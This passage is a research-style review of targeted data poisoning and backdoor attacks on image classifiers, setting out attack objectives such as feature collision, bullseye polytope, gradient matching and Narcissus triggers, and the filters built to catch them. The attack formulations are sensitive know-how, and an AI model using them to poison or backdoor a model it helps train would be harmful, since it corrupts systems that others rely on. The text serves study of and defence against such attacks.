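# Defences against targeted data poisoning: which ones work, and whether learned defences generalise

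## What is a targeted poisoning attack, and what would an effective defence have to do?

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker chooses a few specific mistakes in advance. For example, the model might mislabel one particular photograph, or every photograph with a certain mark, but otherwise work normally.

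The earliest known poisoning attack, in 2006, was against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Attackers have more opportunity now because developers gather much of their training data from the open web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the collection still linked to. That share is about 40,000 images. Real attacks are rarer than laboratory ones. NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in practice but lists a few cases, including one in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

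### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Much of the research in this field uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes (frogs, dogs, aeroplanes and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. A training example is a picture together with its label. A neural network takes the picture as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255 and turns it into ten probabilities, one for each class. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, millions of adjustable numbers usually written θ.

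Training means adjusting θ until the probabilities agree with the labels. The loss measures the disagreement. For a single example it is commonly −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label: about 0.1 if p is 0.9, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The training program takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves every parameter a short step downhill:

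θ ← θ − η∇L

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this step thousands of times. Anyone who supplies a training example therefore influences the parameters each time the program uses that example, and the procedure doesn't check who supplied it.

Just before its final decision, the network represents the picture as a vector, which has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a common small network. The space of these vectors is called the feature space. In a trained network, the vectors for frogs cluster together, as do those for aeroplanes, and the last layer separates the clusters. But distance in feature space is a poor guide to distance in pixels. A change too faint to see can move a frog's vector into the middle of the aeroplane cluster, and many of the attacks exploit this mismatch.

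The two main ways to train a network are from scratch and by transfer learning. Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so the network learns its feature space from the collected data. In transfer learning, the developer downloads a network that somebody else has trained and adapts it to a smaller dataset, often by freezing every layer except the last. An attacker who knows the frozen network can compute each poison's exact position in feature space. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, consider this a realistic danger because most transfer learning starts from the same few public models, and an attacker can prepare poisons that work on all of them. Training from scratch is harder to attack because the feature space keeps changing as the network learns.

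### Indiscriminate, triggerless and backdoor attacks

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, explain the types of poisoning attack with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. An indiscriminate attacker swaps labels between the two, which tilts the decision boundary and raises errors on dogs and parrots in general. A targeted attacker leaves most of the boundary roughly where it was but changes it around one specific dog, the target, so that the model calls that dog a parrot. This attack is triggerless because nobody alters the target's picture. A backdoor attacker teaches the model that a yellow sticker, the trigger, means "parrot", and can then put the sticker on any dog. Many researchers use "targeted" only for triggerless attacks and treat backdoors separately. The wider sense covers both, since in both the attacker decides which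 inputs the model gets wrong.

Either attack is easy for an attacker who controls the labels, because the model will learn from inserted copies of the target labelled "parrot". Research has therefore concentrated on clean-label poisons, whose labels are correct and whose alterations are too small for a person to notice. Human checking does little against them. In an experiment reported by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons that changed only the image.

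Two budgets limit the attacker. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples the attacker controls. Han and colleagues set it at 500 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 1%, in their triggerless tests. The number can be much lower when the training set is small. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied transfer learning with five poisons added to 500 clean images. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Common values are 8 and 16 out of 255, about 3% and 6% of the full range, and Han and colleagues also tested a harsher setting of 22.

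### Why ordinary testing misses the attack

Developers usually check a finished model by measuring its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images it labels correctly. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers this figure noticeably. But if a triggerless attack makes the model mislabel one more image in a test set of 10,000, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, for example from 94.57% to 94.56%.

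Misclassifying the target changes accuracy by less than chance does. Han and colleagues ran one strong triggerless attack against undefended networks on 20 differently poisoned datasets, and it succeeded every time. Clean accuracy averaged 94.57% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, seven times the effect of misclassifying the target. This comparison also favours the defender by assuming that the target is among the test images, which it probably would not be outside the laboratory.

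Backdoors, by contrast, go unnoticed in ordinary testing because the test images do not contain the trigger. Networks that the same team poisoned with the Narcissus backdoor classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, but gave the attacker's chosen answer on 91.2% of images with the trigger added.

Every experiment also needs to measure the attack success rate. For a backdoor attack, this is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. A triggerless attack targets a single input, so researchers repeat the attack with a new target, new poisons and a new training run each time, then calculate the share of attempts that succeed. Defenders in practice can't compute either rate because they don't know the target or the trigger.

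### Who knows what

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker and the defender. In the usual threat model for targeted poisoning, the attacker can alter some training examples but not the training program, and knows a good deal about the system. In the transfer-learning attacks that Han and colleagues tested, the attacker knows the exact pretrained network. In the from-scratch attack, the attacker knows the architecture and training recipe but not the resulting parameters, and so has to prepare the attack on a surrogate, which is the attacker's own stand-in model.

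The attacker is also assumed to have the exact target image. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) object to this assumption in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. If the target is a road sign that a camera will photograph next week in unpredictable light, the attacker cannot have that picture beforehand, and the attack is not guaranteed to work on a slightly different one. High success rates from the laboratory are therefore best read as a worst case, which is useful for testing a defence but may be a poor estimate of the danger to a working system.

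The defender sees one dataset with the poisons mixed in, and does not know how many there are, which input they target or which method produced them. Studies differ on what else the defender may have, so two defences with the same success rate may be solving quite different problems. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) allow no data that is guaranteed to be clean, because once somebody has breached the data pipeline there may be no way to tell what is clean. Han and colleagues allow a small set of training examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, by default 20 clean images and two poisoned ones. De-Pois, an older detector that they discuss, uses 10,000 verified images by default on CIFAR-10.

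### The claim that nothing works

Pessimism about defences is about as old as the research on them. Peri and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "no reliable defense for clean-label attacks has been demonstrated", but this mostly reflected how few defences had been proposed by then. They described themselves as starting the study of such defences for neural networks, and the same abstract presents a filter that found over 99% of the poisons from the two attacks they tried.

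Two years later, there were many defences, and the criticisms had changed. Geiping and colleagues found that each existing defence had at least one of three faults: attackers who know about it can get round it, it reduces accuracy too much, or it does not work against other kinds of poisoning. They also proposed a training method that they said avoided all three. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) begins with a similar list, adds that some defences need too much computation for standard training, and then presents its own filter. These assessments come from researchers introducing a replacement, which may have influenced their judgement.

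Researchers who survey defences have less stake in whether they work than those who propose them, and they have remained pessimistic. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "we are not there yet" in securing machine learning against poisoning, partly because so few defences had been tested against an attacker who was trying to beat them.

In March 2025, NIST described targeted poisoning attacks as "notoriously challenging to defend against". It was referring to clean-label attacks that change the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs. It covers backdoors in a separate chapter, which lists many more countermeasures. NIST gives little support for its claim about targeted attacks. The only formal result it cites is an impossibility proof for subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker targets a whole group of similar inputs and may flip labels. The proof therefore does not settle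 the case of clean-label attacks on a single input. To mitigate targeted poisoning, NIST recommends access controls, data sanitisation, records of where data came from, and differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single example. It gives no measured results for any of them.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, extend this conclusion to both families, writing that most defences applied during training "remain largely ineffective" against clean-label or stealthy backdoor attacks. They cite two works for this claim, from 2021 and 2022, so it can't be taken as a judgement on anything newer.

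These authors mostly claim that every defence so far sacrifices accuracy or generality, or relies on the attacker not knowing how it works. This is weaker than claiming that an effective defence is impossible, which none of them argues. Whether the weaker claim is true depends on what one requires of a defence.

### Five tests

These complaints imply that an effective defence must keep the attack's success rate low, lose little accuracy or training data, work without knowing the attack in advance, withstand an attacker who adapts to it, and need only a practical amount of computation.

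An effective defence has to make the attack succeed less often, but success rates need careful interpretation. A triggerless experiment with 20 attempts can measure success only in steps of 5 percentage points, and 0 successes out of 20 is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of almost 14%. The success rate without a defence matters too. Feature collision, one of the older triggerless attacks, worked only 15 to 35% of the time against the undefended networks of Han and colleagues, so a defence that reduces its success rate to 5% has achieved less than one that does the same to an attack that always works. Peri and colleagues dealt with this by counting only sets of poisons that had already worked without a defence, which makes their percentages hard to compare with those from other studies.

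An effective defence must also preserve accuracy on clean data, because a defender could stop any poisoning attack by throwing the dataset away. At one setting in the experiments of Han and colleagues, their own filter and an earlier one called EPIC both held an attack on models trained from scratch to a 5% success rate. Their filter discarded 897 images on average, while EPIC discarded 20,174, or 40% of the training set. Clean accuracy was 94.9% without a defence, 89.9% with their filter and 87.9% with EPIC. The number of discarded images is therefore not enough to judge a defence, since even the filter that removed far fewer images lost five points of accuracy, which would be too much for many products.

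The third demand is that a defence be attack-agnostic, meaning that it works even when the defender does not know which attack is under way. Cinà and colleagues observe that each defence generally mitigates one attack. Defences can meet this demand to different degrees. Even the method of Geiping and colleagues, which they built for generality, requires the defender to fix in advance the size of perturbation it should withstand, since an attacker with no limit could rewrite the data at will.

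An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poisons against it. Geiping and colleagues describe a general method, in which the attacker includes the filter's measure of oddness in the optimisation and keeps it low. Filters can still help, because poisons that blend in better usually have less effect on the model, and a defence that forces the attacker to use much weaker poisons is useful. But a success rate measured only against attacks published before the defence, with no attempt to get round it, is little evidence of how well the defence would hold up once attackers had studied it.

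Finally, defences differ in how much computing time and human labour they need. NIST describes one detector of backdoored models that requires its user to train thousands of other models first. Han and colleagues' filter takes only half an hour to prepare and four minutes to run over 50,000 images, but someone must first find and confirm two poisoned images of a kind that professional inspectors usually miss.

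## How do the attacks change one prediction, and which targets are easiest to change?

A poisoning attacker can change a prediction only indirectly, by altering training examples. Someone else then runs ordinary training on those examples, and the attack succeeds only if the resulting model mislabels the target.

### One optimisation problem inside another

Write x_t for the target, y_adv for the label the attacker wants it to receive, Δ_i for the change to the pixels of training image x_i, and F(x, θ) for the network's output. The attacker's problem is then

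min over Δ of L(F(x_t, θ(Δ)), y_adv)

subject to θ(Δ) = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ L(F(x_i + Δ_i, θ), y_i)

Each Δ_i must stay within the perturbation budget, and Δ_i is zero for images the attacker doesn't control. The lower line is the developer's normal training on N images with labels y_i. The upper line is the attacker's aim, which is to make the loss on the target small under the wrong label. The poisons affect this loss only through θ(Δ), the parameters that training produces.

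To improve a poison by gradient descent, the attacker has to know how a small change to a pixel would alter the final prediction. Calculating this exactly requires differentiating through the entire training run, because the pixel influences every later update of millions of parameters. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, considered this intractable for deep networks. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, approximated the answer by looking only two training steps ahead, on 24 networks. By Geiping, Fowl and colleagues' count, it still took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. By comparison, Han and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network from scratch in 200 passes.

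Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, have since made it possible to compute exact gradients of the final model's behaviour with respect to its training data. They save a few checkpoints of a training run and recompute the steps between them, which uses little enough memory to work for models with billions of parameters. With standard training recipes the gradients were often infinite or useless, so they had to modify the recipe until the final model responded more smoothly to changes in the data. They then used the method for indiscriminate poisoning, and cut accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, with no limit on how visible the changes were. The same poisoned images lowered the accuracy of a network trained with an unmodified recipe by 10 percentage points. They did not attempt a targeted attack but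 consider it an easier problem, so targeted attacks stronger than those based on the earlier shortcuts may be possible.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the inner problem by assuming transfer learning with a frozen network that the attacker also has. Every image then has a fixed position in feature space. The attacker starts from a base image b, an ordinary member of the class into which the target should fall, and computes the poison

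p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the feature vector of x. The left-hand term draws the poison towards the target in feature space, the right-hand term keeps it looking like b, and β sets the balance between them.

A small example shows why this changes the target's label. Suppose the feature space has two coordinates, u and v. Two frogs are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two aeroplanes are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Suppose also that training picks the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which is the vertical line u = 0, with the frogs on the right. The target, an aeroplane at (−1, 2.5), lies on the left, so the model labels it correctly.

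The attacker now alters a frog picture until its features lie at (−1, 3), half a unit from the target. A person still sees a frog and labels it as one. The line that best separates the three frogs from the two aeroplanes is now 4u + 3v = 0, tilted 37 degrees from the old one. The value of 4u + 3v is 5 at the poison and −5 at the nearest aeroplane, so the line runs midway between them. All five training examples are on the correct side. But at the target 4u + 3v = −4 + 7.5 = 3.5, which is positive, so the model classifies the target as a frog.

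This target was easy to change because it lay apart from the other aeroplanes. If it had been at (−2, 0), directly between them, any straight line that put a poison there on the frog side would also have misclassified an aeroplane. Real feature spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room to tilt the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues measured this tilt in a real network. They retrained the last layer of InceptionV3, a public network with 2,048 features, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus a single poison. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. They warn that this success rate is not typical. The last layer had more adjustable weights than training images, so it was certain to fit the poison. Han and colleagues used 50,000 images and 512 features, so fitting the poison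 was no longer guaranteed, which may partly explain why feature collision failed so often in their tests.

The attacker needs to know the frozen network and the target image, but not the training data. If the developer retrains every layer, a single poison fails, because training corrects the flaws in the early layers that made the frog resemble an aeroplane. The network then represents the poison like the other frogs again. Shafahi and colleagues needed 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, to reach a success rate of about 60% in that setting.

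Feature collision creates a mismatch between a poison's label and the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space. A poison labelled "frog", for example, has mostly aeroplanes as its nearest neighbours. Peri and colleagues' filter checks for such mismatches.

### Bullseye polytope

A poison that collides with the target in one network may miss it in another, because different networks give the same image different feature vectors. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack to address this, surrounding the target with several poisons in feature space. Suppose a linear last layer labels an image "frog" when w·z + c is positive, where z is the image's feature vector. If this number is positive for every poison, it is also positive for any weighted average of their feature vectors, since an average of positive numbers is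 positive. These averages form the convex hull of the poisons, so a target inside it is labelled "frog" whenever the model learns to give all the poisons that label.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, pointed out a weakness in this attack. Its search has no reason to continue once the target is barely inside the hull, and a slightly different network may then place the target outside. Their own attack puts the target at the centre by giving all the poisons equal weight:

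min over p_1, …, p_k of Σ_i ‖φ_i(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ_i(p_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(x_t)‖²

Here k is the number of poisons and φ_i gives the features computed by the attacker's i-th surrogate network. In the two-dimensional example, poisons at (−1.5, 3) and (−0.5, 2) average exactly to the target. Fixing the weights also removed the slowest part of the computation, so preparing five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. Nine other sets of fixed weights were tested to check that centring was what helped, and success generally rose as the weights became more even.

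The attacker in these experiments needs the network's training data, in order to train similar surrogates, but does not need the developer's exact network. When the surrogates had seen none of that data, success fell to between 20 and 25%. Success also rose with the number of poisons. In short runs against a training set of 500 images, it was 28% with three poisons, 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten.

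Aghakhani and colleagues also partly answer the objection that a real attacker won't have the exact target image. They made poisons from the average features of five photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. These poisons worked on 49.56% of photographs from angles the attack had not used, over 16 percentage points more than poisons made from one photograph.

Bullseye polytope also places poisons around the target in feature space, but only their average has to match the target, so each one can lie further away than a feature-collision poison would. If there are enough poisons, the nearest neighbours of each may be other poisons with the same label, in which case its label will no longer look out of place.

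### Gradient matching

When the developer trains from scratch, there is no fixed feature space in which to place the poisons. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues therefore concentrated on the parameter updates. A mislabelled copy of the target works because each time the training program uses it, the program takes a step that makes the wrong label more likely. A clean-label attacker can't insert such a copy, but can shape poisons whose gradients point in the same direction. Let g_t be the gradient of the target's loss under the wrong label, and g_p the sum of the poisons' gradients under their own, correct labels:

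g_t = ∇L(F(x_t, θ), y_adv)

g_p = Σ ∇L(F(x_i + Δ_i, θ), y_i)

The attacker minimises

B(Δ, θ) = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The attack leaves out their lengths because these vary too much during training.

Geiping and colleagues proved that if the training gradient stays aligned with g_t and the steps are small enough, each step that lowers the ordinary training loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The weak point is the assumption that alignment continues, because the attacker optimises the poisons only at the θ of a fully trained clean network. Their measurements give this assumption some support. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after the early phase of training on clean data.

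Besides the target image, the attacker needs to know the network's architecture and have a trained surrogate, and the attack succeeds much less often if the architecture is wrong. Poisons prepared on ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against other ResNet-18 networks but in only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Preparing them on six networks of three designs raised success against VGG11 to 35%. In another test, randomly cropping and flipping the training images, a standard practice, cut success from 100% to 32.5%, but success rose back to 91.25% when the attacker simulated these changes while making the poisons. The attack also works on large datasets such as ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Changing 0.05% of those images, with pixel values altered by at most 8 out of 255, produced an 80% success rate against ResNet-18.

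Geiping and colleagues found that gradient matching produces poisons distributed much like clean images in feature space. The direction of their gradients distinguishes them. But a defender who does not know the target can't compute g_t, and so has to find some other sign that a gradient is unusual.

### Clean-label backdoors

A clean-label backdoor faces a different difficulty. If the attacker adds an arbitrary pattern to pictures of birds correctly labelled "bird", the model can learn the class from the birds and ignore the pattern. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, found that this naive attack fails on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker poisons an extreme share of the class, for example 70%. They designed the trigger δ to be strong evidence for the class in its own right:

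δ* = argmin over δ of Σ L(F(x + δ, θ_s), y_adv)

The sum runs over pictures x that already belong to the class y_adv, and θ_s are the parameters of a surrogate network. The result is a faint pattern that makes any picture, whether or not it shows a bird, look more like a bird to the network. The attacker needs only some examples of that one class and a surrogate trained on loosely related public images. With 25 poisoned birds among 50,000 training images, the network classified 97.36% of test images from other classes as birds when the attacker added the trigger at three times its training strength. The older clean-label attacks in the same comparison reached at most 6%. The standard Narcissus trigger contains a lot of fine, high-frequency noise, which a defender can look for, but Zeng and colleagues avoided this by restricting the trigger to smoother patterns. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives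 its trigger from a formula, without training data or a surrogate.

### Some targets are much easier than others

Studies of triggerless attacks usually report an average over randomly chosen targets, but some targets are easier to change than others. In an early study, Shafahi and colleagues found that an attack with 50 poisons succeeded 53% of the time on randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of the time on the aeroplanes the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

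In *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues measured how much success rates vary between attacks. They used gradient matching to push each of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures of the class "plane" into each of the nine other classes. For each of these 900 attacks, they trained eight networks from different random starts. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight runs, while 17.44% succeeded in three runs or fewer (under 40%).

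They propose three measures for predicting how hard a target is to poison, none of which requires carrying out an attack. The simplest, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of the time that a network gets the target right while it trains on clean data:

EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1{f_m,n(x_t) = y_t}

M is the number of training runs, N the number of passes through the data in each, and y_t the target's true label. The term in the sum is 1 if network m labels the target correctly after pass n, and 0 otherwise. A picture that networks label correctly from early in training onwards has an EPA near 1.

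For each CIFAR-10 class, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 test pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. Among the planes, gradient matching succeeded on 47.28% of attempts in the high group and 93.83% in the low group. Clean networks already mislabel some low-EPA pictures, which might explain part of that gap. But in transfer-learning tests limited to targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training, bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high group and 94.7% of the low group.

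Gradient matching succeeded in 72.5% of attacks on the ten pictures with the highest EPA when the attacker controlled 5% of the training set. It succeeded almost as often, in 70% of attacks, on the ten with the lowest EPA when the attacker controlled only 0.1%. The finished model's confidence could not replace EPA as a measure of how easy a target is to attack. In one comparison, 90.5% of attacks succeeded on targets with a somewhat lower EPA, although the clean model gave their true labels an average probability of 99.99%.

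EPA separates the easiest targets from the hardest better than it ranks ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success (−1 would be a perfect prediction) was −0.511 for bullseye polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching. EPA failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, as low-EPA targets were harder to poison than medium-EPA ones in three of four comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noisy training, since each class has only 500 images.

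EPA also takes no account of which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance does. Starting from clean parameters θ_c, it is the smallest single step that gives the target the wrong label:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(x_t; θ_c − η g) = y_adv}

The vector g is the gradient of the target's loss under the wrong label, and gradient-matching poisons are designed to match its direction. Finding δ for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds and required no training data.

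The remaining measure is a lower bound on the poison budget. Let θ_p be the parameters that this step reaches. Training can settle at θ_p only if the poisons' gradients cancel those of the clean data, so a stronger pull from the clean data calls for more poisons. If ε is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, then

ε ≥ τ = max{(θ_p · ḡ) / K, 0}

where ḡ is the average gradient of the clean data at θ_p and K is a constant that depends on the number of classes. This is a necessary condition, so a budget above τ does not guarantee success. Xu and colleagues also took it from a theorem about two-class linear models and extended it to neural networks.

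For each class, they compared the hardest wrong label to obtain with the easiest. Both δ and τ put the two in the right order for eight of the ten classes, but the margins were small. For planes, δ averaged 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. The two measures are therefore a rough guide to which label an attacker could obtain, but they can't reliably predict the result for a single picture.

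### What the variation means for defenders

The average success rate of attacks doesn't show which targets a defence protects. Of the 900 attacks, 528 had always succeeded. A defence that stopped all the others but none of these would lower the average from 79% to 59%, yet those 528 would work as well as before. Another defence could reach the same average while protecting many of their targets. Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the targets with the highest EPA, since a strong attack should work even there. By contrast, the demanding test for a defence is on the targets with the lowest EPA. Han and colleagues used only 20 targets per setting, which is too few to show such differences.

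A defender could also use the ranking to decide which inputs to guard first. Xu and colleagues suggest giving the most exposed ones extra protection, such as manual inspection or a check on whether several models agree, but they do not test this. The defender would need the inputs in advance, which is realistic for a door camera that recognises a fixed list of staff but not for a service open to anyone's photographs. EPA also comes from training on clean data, whereas the defender's dataset may already contain poisons, and the experiments do not show whether the ranking would still hold in that case.

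Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can compute the same measures and use them to choose easy targets. They consider the added danger small because attackers could already find such targets by trial and error, though with more effort. The measures are also less useful to an attacker who needs to get one particular face or suitcase past a classifier and cannot choose an easier target.

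## Can poisoned examples be found by their neighbours, gradients or influence?

A filter discards training examples that match a fixed description of poison, and the defender trains on the rest. The description may concern an image's neighbours in feature space, its gradient, or its effect on one prediction. Each description comes from observing how particular attacks work, so a filter may miss poisons made another way.

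### Labels that disagree with the neighbours

A feature-collision poison might be labelled "frog" but lie among aeroplanes in feature space. Deep k-NN, a filter that Peri and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for this mismatch. The defender runs every training image through a network, records its feature vector and finds the k other images whose vectors are closest. If the image's label is not the most common one among those k neighbours, the filter drops it.

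Suppose that k = 5 and an attacker has placed two poisoned frogs beside a target aeroplane. Each poison's five nearest neighbours are the other poison and four ordinary aeroplanes, so the vote is four to one for "aeroplane" and the filter drops both poisons. With three poisons, the vote is three to two, and the filter still drops them. With four, each poison's neighbours are the three other poisons and two aeroplanes, so "frog" wins and all four stay in the training set. A larger k brings more aeroplanes into the vote. Peri and colleagues estimate that a k of more than twice the number of poisons should be enough.

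The defender doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k at one to two times the number of training images in a class. Above that, images of a neighbouring class start to outvote ordinary images, and the filter discards too much clean data. The target's class also needs enough images to win the vote. When it had less than about 70% as many as the other classes, the filter stopped fewer attacks, until the researchers evened up the numbers by copying its images.

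In the transfer-learning tests, the filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 convex-polytope poisons, and no attack succeeded afterwards. It also discarded 0.6% of the clean images in the feature-collision test and 4.3% in the convex-polytope test. But the feature vectors came from networks trained only on clean images from the same dataset, so the poisons could not distort the features used to detect them. A developer who trains from scratch on untrusted images would not have such a network.

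Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter against bullseye polytope, using a training set of 500 images. With five poisons, k = 10 cut the attack's success rate from 42.5% to zero. With ten poisons, k = 10 cut it only from 57.75% to 26.5%. Raising k to 22 cut it to 0.25% but also removed about 21 clean images. Most poisons went undetected when they outnumbered the training images of the target's class, which in this experiment would take more than 50 poisons, a tenth of the training set. The filter was also less effective when the target belonged to none of the classes, because the poisons around it then had no cluster of clean neighbours to outvote them.

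Deep k-NN therefore works fairly well against attacks that place poisons around a target in a fixed feature space. Gradient matching instead produces poisons that are distributed much like clean images. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yu Yang, Tian Yu Liu and Baharan Mirzasoleiman tested Deep k-NN against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch. The attack succeeded 25% of the time without a defence and 21% of the time with it. With 100 poisoned datasets, chance alone could explain the difference.

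### A separate cluster inside one class

In many backdoor attacks, the attacker adds a small mark to pictures of aeroplanes, for example, and labels them "bird". The trained network then classifies both real birds and marked aeroplanes as birds, but recognises them by different features. Two filters from 2018 try to detect this difference in features.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search each class for the direction in feature space along which its images vary most. If r_i is the feature vector of image i, r̄ the average for the class and v that direction, the image's score is

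τ_i = ((r_i − r̄) · v)²

If the poisons form a distant group, they account for much of the variation, so v points roughly towards them and their scores are high. The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisons, and the filter removes 1.5 times that many images from every class, starting with the highest scores. The defender then retrains from scratch.

Tran and colleagues proved that this separates the two groups almost completely if

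‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μ's are the average feature vectors of the groups, σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisons' share of the class. If poisons make up 10% of the class, the averages must be at least 7.7σ apart. If they make up 1%, the figure is 24.5σ. The filter may still work when the gap is smaller, but the guarantee favours an attacker who needs few poisons.

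On CIFAR-10, one backdoor used 500 poisons and worked on 92% of triggered images. The spectral signature filter found all 500, and after retraining without them, the backdoor never worked. Against a weaker backdoor, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisons, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2%, close to the 1.2% measured on a clean network. The filter relies on the network's features amplifying the trigger, so the same calculation failed on raw pixels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code.

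The other filter, activation clustering, comes from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). The defender takes the last hidden layer's output for every image in a class, compresses it to ten numbers and uses a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide the images into two clusters. The algorithm always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender must check whether either contains poison. A quick way is to compare their sizes, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30. A more reliable way is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it labels the missing images. It will mostly label real birds correctly, but will label marked aeroplanes as aeroplanes rather than birds.

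With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering separated poisons from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. The poisons made up 10 to 33% of the attacked class in these tests, whereas the Narcissus attack succeeded with 0.5%, or 25 poisons among 5,000 bird images.

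The poisons in both studies also had wrong labels, which Chen and colleagues suggest is why the clusters are so distinct. A marked stop sign labelled as a speed limit still resembles other stop signs, which the network has learned to tell from speed limits. A clean-label attacker puts the trigger on images that really belong to the class, which removes that reason for separate clusters. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tests spectral signatures on poisons that do not show the trigger. There were 100 poisons among 800 images, and the defender knew which class to search and could discard 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisons.

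The split between poisoned and clean examples can disappear even when the poisoned examples are mislabelled. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed the split for a range of published backdoors, then designed new ones that largely avoid it by weakening the link between trigger and label and varying how the trigger appears. Evidence on faint triggers is mixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10 as a trigger that defeats feature clustering, but Tran and colleagues removed backdoors of that kind.

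Both filters worked fairly well against gradient matching, even though that attack uses no trigger. In Yang and colleagues' longer training runs, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, 10% with spectral signatures and 11% with activation clustering. Clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.99% and 90.88% respectively. Some of the benefit may come from discarding data. When Peri and colleagues removed a random 10% of images, a third of the previously successful convex-polytope attacks failed.

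### Isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues' own filter, EPIC, uses gradients and is based on the argument that only some poisons contribute to an attack. In gradient matching, the poisons' gradients have to resemble the gradient of the target under the wrong label. An attacker limited to small pixel changes can achieve this only for some images, depending on how sharply the loss changes around each one. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest subset of 500 poisons that still made the attack succeed. In training from scratch, about 8% of the poisons (40 images) were enough. Transfer learning required around 90%, because only the last layer is trained and its gradient has far fewer dimensions to match.

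Yang and colleagues then argue that these effective poisons can be told apart by their gradients. During training, each poison's gradient moves away from those of its own class and towards the target's. Although the poisons' gradients all approach the same one, they start from different images and take different routes, so for a while each has few near neighbours. In the measurements, this happened after a few passes through the data, before the network had learned the wrong label for the target.

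EPIC trains normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 passes in training from scratch. It then picks a set S of representative images for each class, typically 10 to 30% of the data in total, that minimises

Σ_i min over j in S of ‖∇L_i − ∇L_j‖

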